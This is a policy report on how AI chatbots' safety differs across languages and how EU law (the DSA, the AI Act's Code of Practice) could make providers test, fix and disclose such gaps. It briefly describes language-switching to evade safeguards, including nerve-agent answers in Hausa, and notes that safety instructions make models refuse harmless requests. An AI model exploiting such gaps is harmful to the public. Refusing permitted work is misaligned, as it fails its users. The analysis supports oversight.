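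A provider can reduce the danger without retraining the model by adding a hidden instruction to every conversation, as Üstün and colleagues did before they fine-tuned Aya. With the translated instruction in front of harmful prompts, the model refused 88% of them on average, with a low of 72% in Scottish Gaelic. But such instructions tend to make models refuse harmless requests too, and in some other tasks the instruction's list of forbidden subjects made Aya more likely to write about violence. The fine-tuned version also gave fewer harmful answers, 5% on average compared with 12% with the instruction.

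Another option is to translate each request into English and run it through an English filter. Lucas and colleagues accept that this can catch obvious violations, but object that translation adds delay and cost, loses the context needed to recognise local abuse, and gives attackers a new component to exploit. These are good reasons not to rely on it permanently. They matter less for a provider that needs to block questions about nerve agents in Hausa this week while it prepares something better.

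### Which repairs could be quick

None of these studies reports how long a provider took to close a language gap in a product already in use. The experiments show how well a repair works under controlled conditions, and the only duration they give is the year spent on Aya's human-written data. Training is unlikely to be the slowest part, since RefusEU needed fewer than 35,000 examples for all twelve languages. Finding fluent reviewers and checking that the fix hasn't damaged anything else could easily take longer. A regulator choosing between a 30-day and a 90-day deadline would have no measured repair time to go by.

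Quick repair is most realistic for clearly dangerous requests in languages the model already handles well, such as French, Polish or Slovenian. The provider knows what the answer should be, can generate the training examples automatically and can find people to check them. A repair within weeks seems plausible, although that is an inference from the size of the experiments.

The same approach is worth trying for Hausa, Twi and similar languages, and the results for Zulu and Scottish Gaelic are encouraging. But those results rely on an automated judge and an old model. Newer flagship models probably understand these languages better, which should make fine-tuning more effective, but none of these experiments tested one. A provider would be wise to keep a temporary filter in place until native speakers have confirmed a repair. Where a model barely understands a language, a lasting repair probably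 has to wait for better pre-training.

Bad medical, legal or asylum advice will take longer to fix in almost any language, because making the model refuse doesn't solve the problem and local experts have to say what would solve it.

All of this assumes the provider controls the model people use. A company can update its own chatbot for everyone at once. If it has released a model for download, it can publish a repaired version but can't replace the copies people already have. The versions of Llama that Krasnodębska and colleagues started from show that people can also undo the repair.

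## Why regulators lag behind language-specific gaps

If a provider can close some language gaps within weeks, a regulator that takes two years to act will often be too late. The EU's handling of ChatGPT shows that such delays happen. But most of that delay was unrelated to language, and the relevant law already requires companies to take languages into account.

### How long the ChatGPT case took

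In early 2025 ChatGPT was still just below the DSA's threshold of 45 million monthly users in the EU. Its search feature averaged 41.3 million in the six months to March 2025, up from 11.2 million in the previous period (Gülen, *ChatGPT search hits 41 million monthly active users in Europe*, 2025). Companies have to update these figures only twice a year, and OpenAI published its next one, 120.4 million, on 21 October 2025. The next day, the Commission said it had begun an assessment (Kroet, *ChatGPT could face strictest set of EU rules*, 2025).

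In February 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the European Commission aimed to finish its assessment of ChatGPT by the end of March (Stieffatre, *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a 'Very Large Online Platform'*). The assessment was still open in late April, when *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported a new figure of about 159 million users. The Commission designated ChatGPT on 31 August, five months after its target. The extra duties start four months after its notice to OpenAI, which the Commission gives as "by January 2027".

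The six-month average nearly tripled between March and September 2025, so it probably passed 45 million that spring. January 2027 is about 20 months later. Roughly the first six months passed before OpenAI had to publish a new figure, the Commission's assessment took the next ten, and the law gives companies the last four to prepare.

The assessment took ten months because the Commission had to decide whether a service that writes its own answers, instead of listing links, is a search engine. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) called the numbers "unambiguous" and identified this definition as the open question. Vermeulen and Lemoine had argued in 2023 that such a service could be a search engine, so the Commission had plenty of warning. According to its full press release, the Commission eventually decided that ChatGPT is a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine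 because it can search the web.

The next chatbot with a search function should be quicker to classify. One built into a social network, as Grok is in X, might raise the question again, since a Commission source told Stieffatre that the conclusion would have been different for such a tool.

While the assessment was still under way, OpenAI released GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 within the first two months and began showing advertisements to European users in August 2026, according to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site. Any language gap that a tester had measured in October 2025 would have been in a model that OpenAI had since replaced.

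ChatGPT's users had some protection in the meantime, because the DSA's general duties for search engines already applied and OpenAI offers a form for reporting illegal content. But the form would not have helped the Pashto speaker who received a list of herbal remedies for chest pain, because such a list is usually legal.

### What the DSA says about languages

Article 34 of the DSA lists what the largest services must consider when they assess their risks. Under the adopted text, published by the Council of the EU, the assessment "shall take into account specific regional or linguistic aspects". A company that ignored languages entirely would therefore break the law. Olofsson's complaint that the EU does not require equal performance across languages was about the AI Act and remains correct there, but other EU law does address language.

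Article 34 also covers harm to ordinary users better than the Code of Practice does. Services must assess risks that include harm to public health, to people's physical and mental well-being, and to fundamental rights such as non-discrimination. Poor health advice in Pashto could fall under all three. Services must also assess intentional manipulation, which could include switching languages to get past safeguards.

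The article covers risks "in the Union" and does not limit them to the EU's official languages. The duty therefore covers risks to a Pashto speaker in Hamburg as much as risks to a German speaker.

The article's weakness is the phrase "take into account". The article names no languages, prescribes no tests and sets no limit on the rate of unsafe responses. One company could test its chatbot in 40 languages with native speakers. Another could write a paragraph saying it had considered linguistic diversity and found the risks manageable. Both could claim to have complied, and someone would have to decide whether the second had done enough.

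Independent auditors are the first to judge each service. They must examine it at least once a year and give an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". With either of the last two, they recommend changes and a timeframe, and the company has a month to say what it will do. But the DSA requires auditors to have technical competence and expertise in risk management, not knowledge of any language. Its requirement to publish moderation figures for each official EU language does not help either, because it applies to platforms and not to search engines.

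The Commission could make Article 34 more useful without a new law, because it can issue guidelines, after a public consultation, on how services should reduce particular risks. Guidelines on health advice, for example, could recommend that a chatbot's operator identify which languages its European users write in and have native speakers check the answers in each of the most common ones. Companies could depart from the guidelines, but they would have to explain why their own method was adequate.

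It is unclear how much of ChatGPT these duties cover. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that earlier designations did not always cover a whole product. For example, the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network but not for its messaging. They also see a case for treating ordinary chat as a "related system" of the search feature, which would bring it into the risk assessment. The Commission had not published the text of its decision by 6 November 2026, so outsiders could not check its reasoning.

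The distinction between answers given with and without a web search may matter less for safeguards than for the law. If the same model gives both kinds of answer, retraining it to give better advice in Pashto would improve them all, though a filter that checked only search-based answers would not affect the rest.

### Regulators depend on what companies tell them

The user figures that led to ChatGPT's designation came from OpenAI. On its list of designated services, the European Commission notes that providers report these numbers and that it may still assess how they calculated them. The DSA also lets the Commission designate a service using other information, after giving the company ten working days to respond. The Commission could therefore have acted on outside estimates in the summer of 2025, although the question of definition would still have delayed it.

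Regulators depend even more on companies for information about language gaps. Only the company knows how many people write to its chatbot in Kurdish, and the company writes its own risk assessment. The Commission and the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, can request the supporting documents, but a company that has never tested its model in Kurdish has no results to give them. Uppadhyay and colleagues found that few developers report safety tests in several languages.

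If a regulator asks a company for safety test results in Kurdish and receives none, it learns that the company can't support any claim about safety in Kurdish. That may be enough to start a case under a law that requires companies to consider linguistic aspects.

The European Board for Digital Services, a body of national regulators, has to report each year on the main risks that companies and other sources identify. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) criticises the first report as largely a descriptive compilation. Readers of that report can't trace particular claims to their sources. If the Board reported that moderation was weaker in small languages, a reader might not know whether the evidence came from a company, a regulator or a researcher.

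The DSA requires the Board to break risks down by member state, which makes a problem in Latvian easier to spot than one in Arabic. Arabic speakers live in many EU countries but are a minority in each, so a weakness that affects them everywhere might not stand out in any one country's figures.

Outside researchers can fill some of this gap. Designation allows vetted researchers to request internal data from OpenAI, but the procedure has started slowly. According to PPC Land, Germany's regulator had received eight such applications for various services by the end of 2025, and the applicants had withdrawn six of them. Researchers can also use a chatbot in two languages and compare the answers, as Taraaz did, which requires no one's permission. This can show that a gap between languages exists, but they would still need the company's data to find out how many people it affects.

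### Few regulators can test in many languages

A regulator that doesn't trust a company's figures can run its own tests if it has the staff. In July 2025 the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter warned that the EU's AI Office was understaffed. In a statement that appears in Zacherl's copy of the Code, they supported expanding its AI safety unit to 100 people and the whole team implementing the AI Act to 200. They also said it was "nobody's job" at the Office to follow frontier AI developments. They wanted it to recruit as the UK's AI Security Institute does, by approaching technical experts directly and paying them far more than the usual government salary.

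The statement does not mention languages, and the Office could hire 100 engineers without gaining anyone who reads Hausa. For the EU's official languages, though, a shortage of speakers is a weak reason not to test. If 9% of answers are unsafe, testers have to grade about 550 to find 50 unsafe ones. Testing one model in all 24 official languages would mean grading about 13,200 answers, which would take about 440 hours at two minutes each. EU institutions already employ translators in these languages, so they could find enough readers for everyday questions about health or law.

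Answers to questions about weapons are harder to grade because graders need technical knowledge and permission to see dangerous material, as well as the language. EU institutions also have no permanent staff who work in languages such as Twi and Pashto, which makes answers in those languages harder to grade. Regulators could share the work, as the public bodies in the Singapore-led joint test did, but the full account of that test appeared only the following year, when the models were out of date.

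Even where local regulators have the right language skills, they may have to communicate their findings in English. On its help page *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*, OpenAI asks European authorities to write to it in English. If they must use another language, OpenAI runs the message through translation tools and replies in English. The Code is officially available only in English, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which offers AI-generated translations.

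Translating into English is convenient for routine correspondence but less suitable for evidence about language. Suppose a Latvian regulator finds that a chatbot refuses a dangerous question asked in formal Latvian but answers it when it is asked in slang. Translation may remove the difference between the two versions. In tests by Kanepajs and colleagues, machine translation into Latvian made some dangerous prompts harmless, and translation from Latvian can do the same. The regulator would do better to send the original prompts and answers with an explanation in English.

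### Where a regulator's mandate ends

The EU's laws protect people in the EU, so Article 34 of the DSA does not require OpenAI to consider a Twi speaker in Ghana, even if that person uses the same model as someone in Berlin. PPC Land notes that the DSA does not yet apply in Iceland, Norway or Liechtenstein either, so it covers Icelandic speakers in Copenhagen but not in Reykjavik.

The border matters less for misuse. Someone anywhere in the world could get instructions for a nerve agent by writing in Twi and use them to attack a European city. The Code's duties concern the risk the model creates for the EU, wherever the user is, so a provider could not justify leaving Twi out of its tests by saying that few Europeans speak it.

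Companies may also extend fixes beyond the EU because maintaining one model is simpler than maintaining two. If OpenAI improved its Arabic answers for users in France, people in Morocco would probably benefit. But they could not rely on this, because the company could instead add a filter only for European users. European rules also would not lead the company to start with a language that hardly anyone in Europe speaks.

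Other jurisdictions could cover those languages, but their AI laws contain little about differences in safety between languages. South Korea's AI Basic Act does not address equal performance across languages, as Olofsson noted. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a report with each new model that lists, among other things, the languages it supports. Developers do not have to report how safe the model is in each language, so a report could list Swahili next to English without disclosing that the safeguards were weaker in Swahili.

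### Harms that the rules leave out

Some language gaps will escape the EU's rules however quickly regulators work. The Code's safety chapter applies to "models with systemic risk and not AI systems" (*Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security*, 2025). Providers must consider the software around a model where it affects the model's risks, but a small firm that turns the model into a chatbot has no duties under this chapter. Even among model providers, the experts who led the drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 would be subject to it.

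These providers must always examine four risks, including weapons and large cyberattacks, but poor advice to ordinary users is not one of them. The table shows how the Code and the DSA apply to six examples.

| Example | Safety testing under the Code | Extra duties under the DSA |
|---|---|---|
| A leading model gives help with a nerve agent in Hausa but not in English | Covered | Only if the model is part of a designated service |
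| ChatGPT searches the web and gives poor health advice in Pashto | Probably not covered | Covered from January 2027 |
| ChatGPT gives the same advice without searching | Probably not covered | Unsettled |
| Google's Gemini app gives the same advice | Probably not covered | Not covered, because the Commission has not designated the app |
| A small model on someone's phone agrees with a false belief in Khmer | Not covered | Not covered |
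| An aid agency's chatbot tells a political refugee to contact the embassy of the country they fled | Probably not covered | Not covered, because too few people use it |

The fifth and most troubling example is small models that people can run on their own devices. They had some of the largest language gaps in the tests by Shah and colleagues, but the rules for systemic risk were never meant for them. The AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a measure of total computing. The experts who drafted the safety chapter want the Commission to narrow these rules further, because hundreds of models may soon exceed that threshold.

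Supporters of a narrower rule have a good reason, since the AI Office's staff could not examine hundreds of models properly, and a catastrophic weapon is more likely to involve one of the best models. But a narrower rule would give the Office even less authority over the models in which Khmer speakers have the weakest protection. Someone else would have to take responsibility for those models, such as a consumer protection agency or the government of a country where people use them.

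Three large providers, Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek, are also not on the European Commission's list of signatories to the Code. They still have to comply with the AI Act if they offer their models in the EU, but they have not promised to follow the Code's detailed procedures, so the AI Office has to find out how each provider meets its duties.

### Whether reports can keep up with new models

The Code requires signatories to assess a model's risks and report to the AI Office before they release the model. This is faster than the laws requiring a report once a year, which critics often contrast with AI models that change every few weeks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the same assessment and reporting process applies before a significant update. If a provider deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines its earlier safety case, the provider must finish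 a new assessment before users get the changed version.

Providers must also update the report on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip an update if the model has not changed, if they will release a more capable one within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to one they have already assessed. If a provider has reason to believe between updates that its case for the model's safety no longer holds, it must revise the report within "a reasonable amount of time".

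Suppose a company releases a model in January, and in February a researcher shows that it explains how to make a nerve agent when asked in Hausa. The company can't wait until July to tell the AI Office, because its report presumably said the model would refuse such requests. It could argue that one researcher's finding does not materially undermine the report, but this would be a weak argument for a weapon capable of mass killing. The same argument might succeed for a less serious weakness, such as a moderate rise in manipulative answers in Slovenian.

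The Code's reports can therefore keep up with new models in principle, but they won't include a language gap that the company never looked for. A company that tests every new version promptly, but only in English, can meet every deadline without sending the AI Office any information about the model's safety in Hausa.

The DSA is slower, requiring a risk assessment once a year and before a service introduces functions likely to have a critical impact on the risks. It does not specify whether a new model counts as such a function. The law firm Slaughter and May expects these assessments to be harder for AI services than for traditional platforms, because AI services change quickly and there is little guidance. An annual assessment of ChatGPT could describe several models, some of which OpenAI will have withdrawn before anyone reads it.

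Enforcement takes even longer. The European Commission designated the shopping platform Temu on 31 May 2024 and opened proceedings five months later. It issued preliminary findings in July 2025, fined Temu €200 million in May 2026 and accepted the company's corrective plan in October 2026. At the same pace, a fine against OpenAI would come in August 2028 and an accepted corrective plan in January 2029.

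PPC Land reports that the Commission fined Temu for failing to assess the risks of illegal products properly. That part of the case is encouraging, because it means a company that treats the linguistic part of Article 34 as a formality also risks a fine, even if nobody can prove that a particular user came to harm.

### How much regulators could do with existing powers

The Commission has also moved much faster. On 22 April 2024 it opened proceedings over TikTok Lite, a version of the video app, and announced that it intended to impose interim measures. Within two days TikTok had decided to suspend the functions in question, which was the step that mattered most to users. In August, 105 days after opening the case, the Commission accepted commitments that made the outcome binding.

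TikTok could comply by switching something off. If ChatGPT were giving out weapon recipes in Hausa, OpenAI could similarly block those requests until it had retrained the model. But it could not switch off poor health advice in Pashto without refusing all health questions in Pashto. Emergency powers are therefore much better suited to stopping misuse than to fixing weak protection for ordinary users.

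By early December 2026, the Commission had held its enforcement powers over providers of general-purpose models for four months. Article 91 of the AI Act lets it demand documents and information from a provider, and Article 92 lets it evaluate a model. Neither article mentions languages, but both are broad enough to cover language-specific testing. An official can ask a provider for its jailbreak results in Hausa, and if there are none, the AI Office can commission a test.

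Providers that sign the Code must also watch for problems after release. Zacherl's copy lists methods they can use, such as user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, bug bounties and regular conversations with affected groups. With a bug bounty, for example, a company could pay Twi speakers for each serious weakness they report. The Code does not specify which languages these channels must support. OpenAI's point of contact for European users is an AI chat interface, with a telephone number as the alternative, so someone reporting a problem with a chatbot's Pashto may have to describe it in Pashto to another chatbot.

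Signatories must also give enough independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including the versions with the fewest safeguards, unless a model counts as similarly safe to one already assessed. This access would be especially useful for studying language gaps. If both the version without safeguards and the released version answer a dangerous question well in Hausa, the safeguards have failed. If the version without safeguards produces nonsense, the model probably lacks the ability, and the released version's harmless answers are weak evidence about its safeguards. Outsiders who can test only the released product have trouble telling these situations apart.

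Deadlines for reporting serious incidents are short. They start when the company learns that its model was involved:

| What the model contributed to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

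These rules cover more than the Code's rules on testing. Harm to one person's health is enough to make an incident serious, so an answer that led a patient to treat a dangerous illness with herbs could count, although the Code probably does not require anyone to test for such answers. The company must later explain the cause and include the prompts that led to the harm, which would show the language. If several reports involved Pashto, the AI Office could notice the pattern.

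But the company has to hear about the harm first. The patient may not know that the answer was bad, and the doctor who eventually sees the patient may not know that a chatbot was involved. If either of them makes the connection, they still need to find someone who will take a report in a language they speak. The two-day deadline works well for a power failure because everyone notices it, but a 15-day deadline makes no difference when nobody notices the harm.

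Under the Code's transparency chapter, businesses that build on a model can also ask its provider for the information they need to understand the model's capabilities and limitations, and the provider must supply it, normally within 14 days. A firm building a chatbot for asylum seekers could ask how safely the model answers in Pashto. If the provider replied that it had not tested this, the firm would know that it had to run its own tests or choose another model. Providers of free and open-source models do not have this duty unless the model carries systemic risk, so firms that use small open models, where the gaps tend to be larger, have less right to an answer.

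New legislation would help most with harms and models that the current rules leave out, such as poor advice from an undesignated chatbot. It would do little to help a regulator that has no Hausa speakers or never asks about Hausa. In January 2027 the Commission can request the linguistic part of OpenAI's first risk assessment and the documents behind it. If OpenAI has tested ChatGPT carefully in the languages Europeans use, other companies will have an example to follow, but if it has only written a paragraph about linguistic diversity, the Commission can open proceedings under existing law.

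## What a duty to disclose known gaps could require

Very large online platforms must already publish some figures on the moderation of users' posts in each official EU language. The figures do not cover answers written by AI, but platforms have reported under this duty since 2023, and their record is the best available guide to how companies would treat a similar duty for chatbots.

### What Article 42(2) requires

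Article 42(2) of the DSA, which Hannes Snellman's *Art. 42 DSA* reproduces, requires platforms to report every six months how many people they assign to moderation, "broken down by each applicable official language of the Member States", and to describe those people's "qualifications and linguistic expertise". Platforms must also give "indicators of accuracy" for their automated moderation in each official language.

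This duty does not apply to ChatGPT, because the Commission designated it as a search engine and the second paragraph of Article 42 mentions only platforms. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) marks that paragraph as not applicable to Bing and Google Search in a table of the first DSA audits. Article 42 does require general reports from both platforms and search engines, so OpenAI will have to publish how many people use ChatGPT in Malta, but not how well its moderation works in Maltese.

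Legislators could extend the paragraph to search engines by adding a few words. That would help chatbot users only if legislators also changed what companies measure, because a company could moderate Maltese posts perfectly while its chatbot gave dangerous health advice in Maltese.

### What platforms have reported

The duty has exposed some gaps. Kroet reports in *TikTok rolls out more European content oversight* that in the first half of 2024 TikTok had 1,498 moderators for English, six for Estonian and none for Maltese or Irish. TikTok also said that it covered at least one official language of every member state. This was true, because English is an official language of Malta and Ireland, but it did not show that TikTok had no moderators for Maltese. Publishing the figures did not quickly fix this, since Kroet writes that TikTok "still" had none.

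Many platforms left out the language figures. Zornetta examined the first round of independent audits, from 2024, in which eight of the 17 platforms failed to get a clean result on Article 42(2). Booking.com omitted accuracy rates for five official languages, and Amazon organised its figures by national store. X declined to discuss its moderators' linguistic expertise with the auditors.

The European Commission then tried to make the reports uniform. Its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) set out a template that companies must fill in, and the first reports to use it appeared in early 2026. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci checked the reports from the eight largest social media platforms in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026). The table compares their findings with those of the earlier audits.

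| Platform | 2024 audit result on Article 42(2) | Accuracy figures for the second half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram | Partly compliant | All 24 official languages |
| LinkedIn | Inconclusive | 22 languages |
| X | Not compliant | 7 languages |
| Snapchat and YouTube | Partly compliant | By country |
| TikTok | Compliant | By country |
| Pinterest | Compliant | No breakdown |

(In one passage, Trujillo and colleagues describe LinkedIn's figures as being by country, which contradicts their main results.)

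Meta made the clearest progress. Auditors had criticised Facebook and Instagram for not giving accuracy figures by language, and both now give them for every official language. Snapchat and YouTube had received the same criticism and still don't comply. TikTok and Pinterest had passed their audits, but that may be due more to how the audits were done than to what the platforms disclosed. Zornetta points out that auditors had no agreed criteria and that platforms could largely set the standards they were assessed against.

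Figures by country are a poor substitute for figures by language. Most posts in Ireland are in English, so readers can learn almost nothing about posts in Irish from TikTok's figure for Ireland. Snapchat explained that it doesn't generally track the language of posts, many of which are images. A chatbot operator would have a weaker excuse, because most users write to a chatbot in words and software can usually identify the language.

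### Why complete figures can still mislead

Facebook reported an overall accuracy of 1.0000 for its automated moderation but a recall of 0.52, meaning that its systems caught only 52% of the content they should have caught. Both figures can be correct because most posts are harmless. Suppose 1,000 posts in a million break the rules, and a system catches 520 of them and wrongly removes 22 others. It has made 502 mistakes in a million decisions, so its accuracy is 99.95%, even though it missed almost half the harmful posts. YouTube reported an accuracy of 0.9892 and a recall of 0.0015 for users' content.

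The template requires companies to report accuracy, recall and precision (the share of removed posts that had broken the rules), so readers can at least see the contradiction. If the template had required only "accuracy", Facebook could have published the perfect score alone. A disclosure duty for AI therefore has to specify which measures companies must report, as well as which languages they must cover.

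Readers also need a way to check the figures. Platforms must record individual moderation decisions in a public EU database, and Trujillo and colleagues compared these records with the companies' reports. YouTube reported taking about 30 million actions on its own initiative against users' content for breaking its terms, but the database contained only about 170,000. No one can make this comparison by language. In *Trading nuance for scale?*, Papaevangelou and Votta (2025) studied 439 million of these records and criticised the DSA for not requiring platforms to state the language of the content they moderate.

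The European Commission is more positive, saying in *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) that the common format lets researchers and journalists compare platforms easily. This is partly right, since Trujillo's team could not have checked the reports so thoroughly without it. But all eight platforms made errors in format, timing, consistency or completeness. TikTok used country codes for seven languages in its staffing file, and X listed more English-speaking moderators than it had moderators in total.

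Verfassungsblog's *Hack the DSA* (2025), which reports on a workshop of 30 experts held before the template reports appeared, makes the broader criticism that companies treat DSA reports as box-ticking, caring more about publishing a document than explaining what they do. It also warns that a rigid template could encourage "cosmetic compliance". Trujillo and colleagues want tighter control of the format, including automatic checks that would reject a faulty report before publication.

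These recommendations conflict less than they seem to. An automatic check can establish that the row for Maltese exists and contains a number, which would have caught several of the failures in the table. But to establish that the number is meaningful, a company also has to explain its method, and someone who reads Maltese has to repeat part of the test.

### What counts as a "known" gap

A duty to disclose known gaps in AI safety needs a definition of "known". The narrowest definition would cover only gaps that a provider has found in its own tests. A regulator could enforce this by demanding the test results, but a provider that ran no tests would have nothing to disclose.

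A broader definition would include gaps that outsiders have reported in enough detail for the provider to repeat the test. A report would need to include the prompts, the answers, the date and the model version. The provider could have, for example, 30 days to check the report. After that, the gap would count as known unless the provider could show that the report was wrong. The asylum tests by Taraaz would qualify, but a complaint that "the chatbot is bad at Kurdish" would be too vague.

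The broadest definition of a known gap would also cover gaps that a careful provider would have found. If 50,000 people a month asked a chatbot for medical advice in Arabic and its provider had never checked the answers, the law would treat the provider as if it knew about any serious weakness. This is close to a duty to test, but less predictable, because a court would decide afterwards how careful the provider should have been.

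A simpler rule would use the middle definition and add an explicit duty to test in certain languages, such as those with more than a set number of users. Providers would then know in advance what they had to do. The law should also count a result as known when the provider's testing staff have it, because otherwise senior managers could avoid the duty by not reading the test reports.

### When a gap is large enough to report

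Tests of two languages almost never give identical results, so the duty needs a threshold. Suppose a provider puts 500 health questions to its chatbot in English and the same 500 in Pashto. It gets 15 unsafe answers in English (3%) and 45 in Pashto (9%), a gap of 6 percentage points. The real gap could be smaller or larger, because another 500 questions would give somewhat different results. A standard formula gives the likely range:

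95% interval = (p₂ − p₁) ± 1.96 × √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n ]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two unsafe response rates and n is the number of questions in each language. The square root comes to about 1.5 percentage points, so the interval is 6 ± 2.9, or roughly 3 to 9 points. Chance alone is therefore an unlikely explanation for the gap. (When both languages use the same questions, a method for paired results is more exact and usually gives a narrower interval.)

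A rule could require disclosure when the measured gap is at least 3 points and the whole interval is above zero. Setting the minimum at 3 points is a political choice, but without some minimum, a provider that ran very large tests would have to report trivial differences that a less careful competitor would never detect.

The rule also has to deal with small tests. If the provider had asked only 100 questions in each language and got the same percentages, the interval would run from about −0.5 to 12.5 points. Because that interval includes zero, the provider would have no gap to report, even though the real gap could be as large as 12.5 points. A provider could exploit this by running small tests. The remedy is to let it report "no large gap" only if the top of the interval is below 3 points, and to treat everything else as inconclusive.

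| Questions per language | Unsafe in English | Unsafe in Pashto | 95% interval for the gap | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 3% | 9% | 3.1 to 8.9 points | Gap found |
| 100 | 3% | 9% | −0.5 to 12.5 points | Inconclusive |
| 500 | 3% | 3% | −2.1 to 2.1 points | No large gap |
| 100 | 3% | 3% | −4.7 to 4.7 points | Inconclusive |

An inconclusive result would oblige the provider to test more, so small tests would no longer be a way out.

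Some measured gaps will be false alarms. When there is no real gap, the interval still lies entirely above zero about once in 40 comparisons. A provider that tested ten types of harm in the 23 official languages other than English would make 230 comparisons and get about six such results on average. The 3-point minimum would remove some, and a second test with new questions would remove most of the rest. The provider should repeat the test before it warns the public, but within a fixed time, so that it can't keep testing until it gets a result it likes.

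The interval accounts only for chance variation in which questions the provider asked, not for translation errors or an automated judge's mistakes.

A threshold based only on the gap would also miss chatbots that are unsafe in every language, such as the Grok models that Zhang and colleagues tested. The law could therefore also require providers to disclose the rate of unsafe responses in any language, including English, where it exceeds a fixed limit, such as 10%.

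For weapons that could kill many people, a single harmful answer that testers can reproduce should be enough to require a report to the regulator. A threshold based on the percentage of unsafe responses could miss these failures, because a chatbot that explains how to make a nerve agent in response to one prompt in 500 has an unsafe response rate of only 0.2%.

### What each audience needs to know

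Providers would file their test results on a standard form. The form should list every language in which a significant number of people use the product, including languages the provider doesn't advertise, and mark each as "gap found", "no large gap", "inconclusive" or "untested". Without the "untested" status, readers could mistake a language that nobody has tested for one that passed.

For each tested language, the form should give the rate of unsafe responses for each type of harm. It should also give the number of questions, who or what graded the answers, the share of harmless requests the model refused, and the date by which the provider expects to fix any gap. The DSA template already has a column where companies must explain and justify their indicators. A similar column would let a provider explain, for instance, that it wrote its Pashto questions from scratch because the English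 ones didn't fit.

Not everyone needs all of this. Tiered disclosure means giving full detail to regulators, less to deployers and vetted researchers, and a summary to the public. For the gap in Pashto health advice, the three versions might look like this (all details are invented):

| Recipient | Entry |
|---|---|
| Regulator | Model version 4.1; test dates 2–6 March. Pashto-speaking doctors wrote 500 health questions, with English versions. Unsafe answers: 15 in English, 45 in Pashto. Gap: 6 points (95% interval 3 to 9). Second test, with new questions: 7 points. Two doctors graded every answer and agreed on 95%. In 31 of the 45 unsafe Pashto answers, the model did not recommend urgent care when it should have. Harmless questions refused: 2% in English, 4% in Pashto. About 40,000 people in the EU use the chatbot in Pashto each month. All questions and answers attached. Warning to users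 in place since 20 March; retrained model due 30 May. |
| Deployers and vetted researchers | In Pashto, 9% of answers to health questions were unsafe, compared with 3% in English (500 questions each, graded by doctors). The commonest fault was a failure to recommend urgent care for serious symptoms. Have a Pashto speaker check health answers, or do not offer them in Pashto. Retrained model due 30 May. |
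| Public | This chatbot gives unsafe health advice more often in Pashto than in English. If you have serious symptoms, contact a doctor or emergency services, whatever the chatbot tells you. We expect to fix this by 30 May. |

The public entry leaves out the statistics because a user needs to know what to do. It still would not be enough for someone who can't see a doctor because they are undocumented. An aid agency that offers the chatbot could add the address of a clinic that treats undocumented people, but only if the agency had also received the warning.

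For a weakness that helps people make weapons, the regulator's entry would be just as detailed, but the public entry might not name the language until the provider had fixed the weakness, because attackers could use the information.

EU law already has tiers of this kind. Under Article 42(5) of the DSA, platforms and search engines may remove details from their published risk assessments and audit reports if publication might "cause significant vulnerabilities for the security of its service", among other reasons. They must still send the complete version to the regulators and explain each removal. This exception could cover a language-specific jailbreak in OpenAI's first risk assessment. But the company initially decides what to remove, so it could also use the exception to hide an embarrassing result. A new duty could set an expiry date for each removal, after which the company would have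 to publish the detail or ask the regulator for more time.

Article 40 gives vetted researchers access to data. Under the adopted text published by the Council of the EU, they must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and show that they can keep the data secure. A company can object within 15 days that a request would endanger its security, but it must propose another way to provide suitable data. A researcher could use Article 40 to request the 1,000 questions and answers in the Pashto example, but only from a designated service such as ChatGPT.

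### What businesses can already ask a model provider

Firms that build products on a model can already ask its provider for information. Under Measure 1.2 of the European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), signatories must answer within 14 days, "save for exceptional circumstances". The answer only has to cover what is relevant to the firm's product and its duties under the AI Act.

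A firm that serves asylum seekers could ask how many health and legal questions the provider tested in each language, who graded the answers and how many were unsafe. A known gap in Pashto is a limitation that matters for this product. The provider would struggle to argue that the firm could understand the model without that information, though it could withhold trade secrets.

The measure has three weaknesses as a way of disclosing language gaps. First, it doesn't require the provider to run any tests. Second, it depends on the firm knowing what to ask and when. A firm that asked in January might not hear about a gap the provider found in February unless it asked again or the provider added the gap to its standard documentation, which the provider has to keep up to date. Third, only businesses that build a model into their own systems have the right to ask, so an aid agency that buys a finished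 chatbot has to rely on the firm that built it.

Customers can fix some of this by contract. An aid agency could require its supplier to ask the model provider about each language the agency serves, repeat the question whenever the model changes, and pass on the answers. Even a small supplier with little power to negotiate with a large model provider could do this, because it would only be using a right it already has.

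A law could go further by requiring providers to notify every business customer within 14 days of confirming a gap, without waiting for a request. Providers know who pays for access to their models, so they could easily send the notice. They often can't identify the people who have downloaded an open model, so they would have to publish the warning on the download page.

The chapter does little for the public because it only encourages signatories to consider publishing the information. But its documentation form could be a useful starting point for a tiered system. According to the European Union's introductory note, the form indicates whether each item is for firms building on the model, the AI Office or national authorities. The Commission could add a section on safety by language without creating a new procedure.

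### How soon to disclose, and in which language

The DSA's reporting schedule is too slow for disclosing known gaps. Companies report on each half-year within two months of its end, so a gap that a company finds on 1 July might not become public until the end of February. Risk assessments can take even longer to become public. A company must send each one to the regulators when it is complete but can wait to publish it until three months after receiving the auditors' report. OpenAI's first assessment is due by January 2027, and the first audit could take until early 2028, so the public might not see the assessment until spring 2028.

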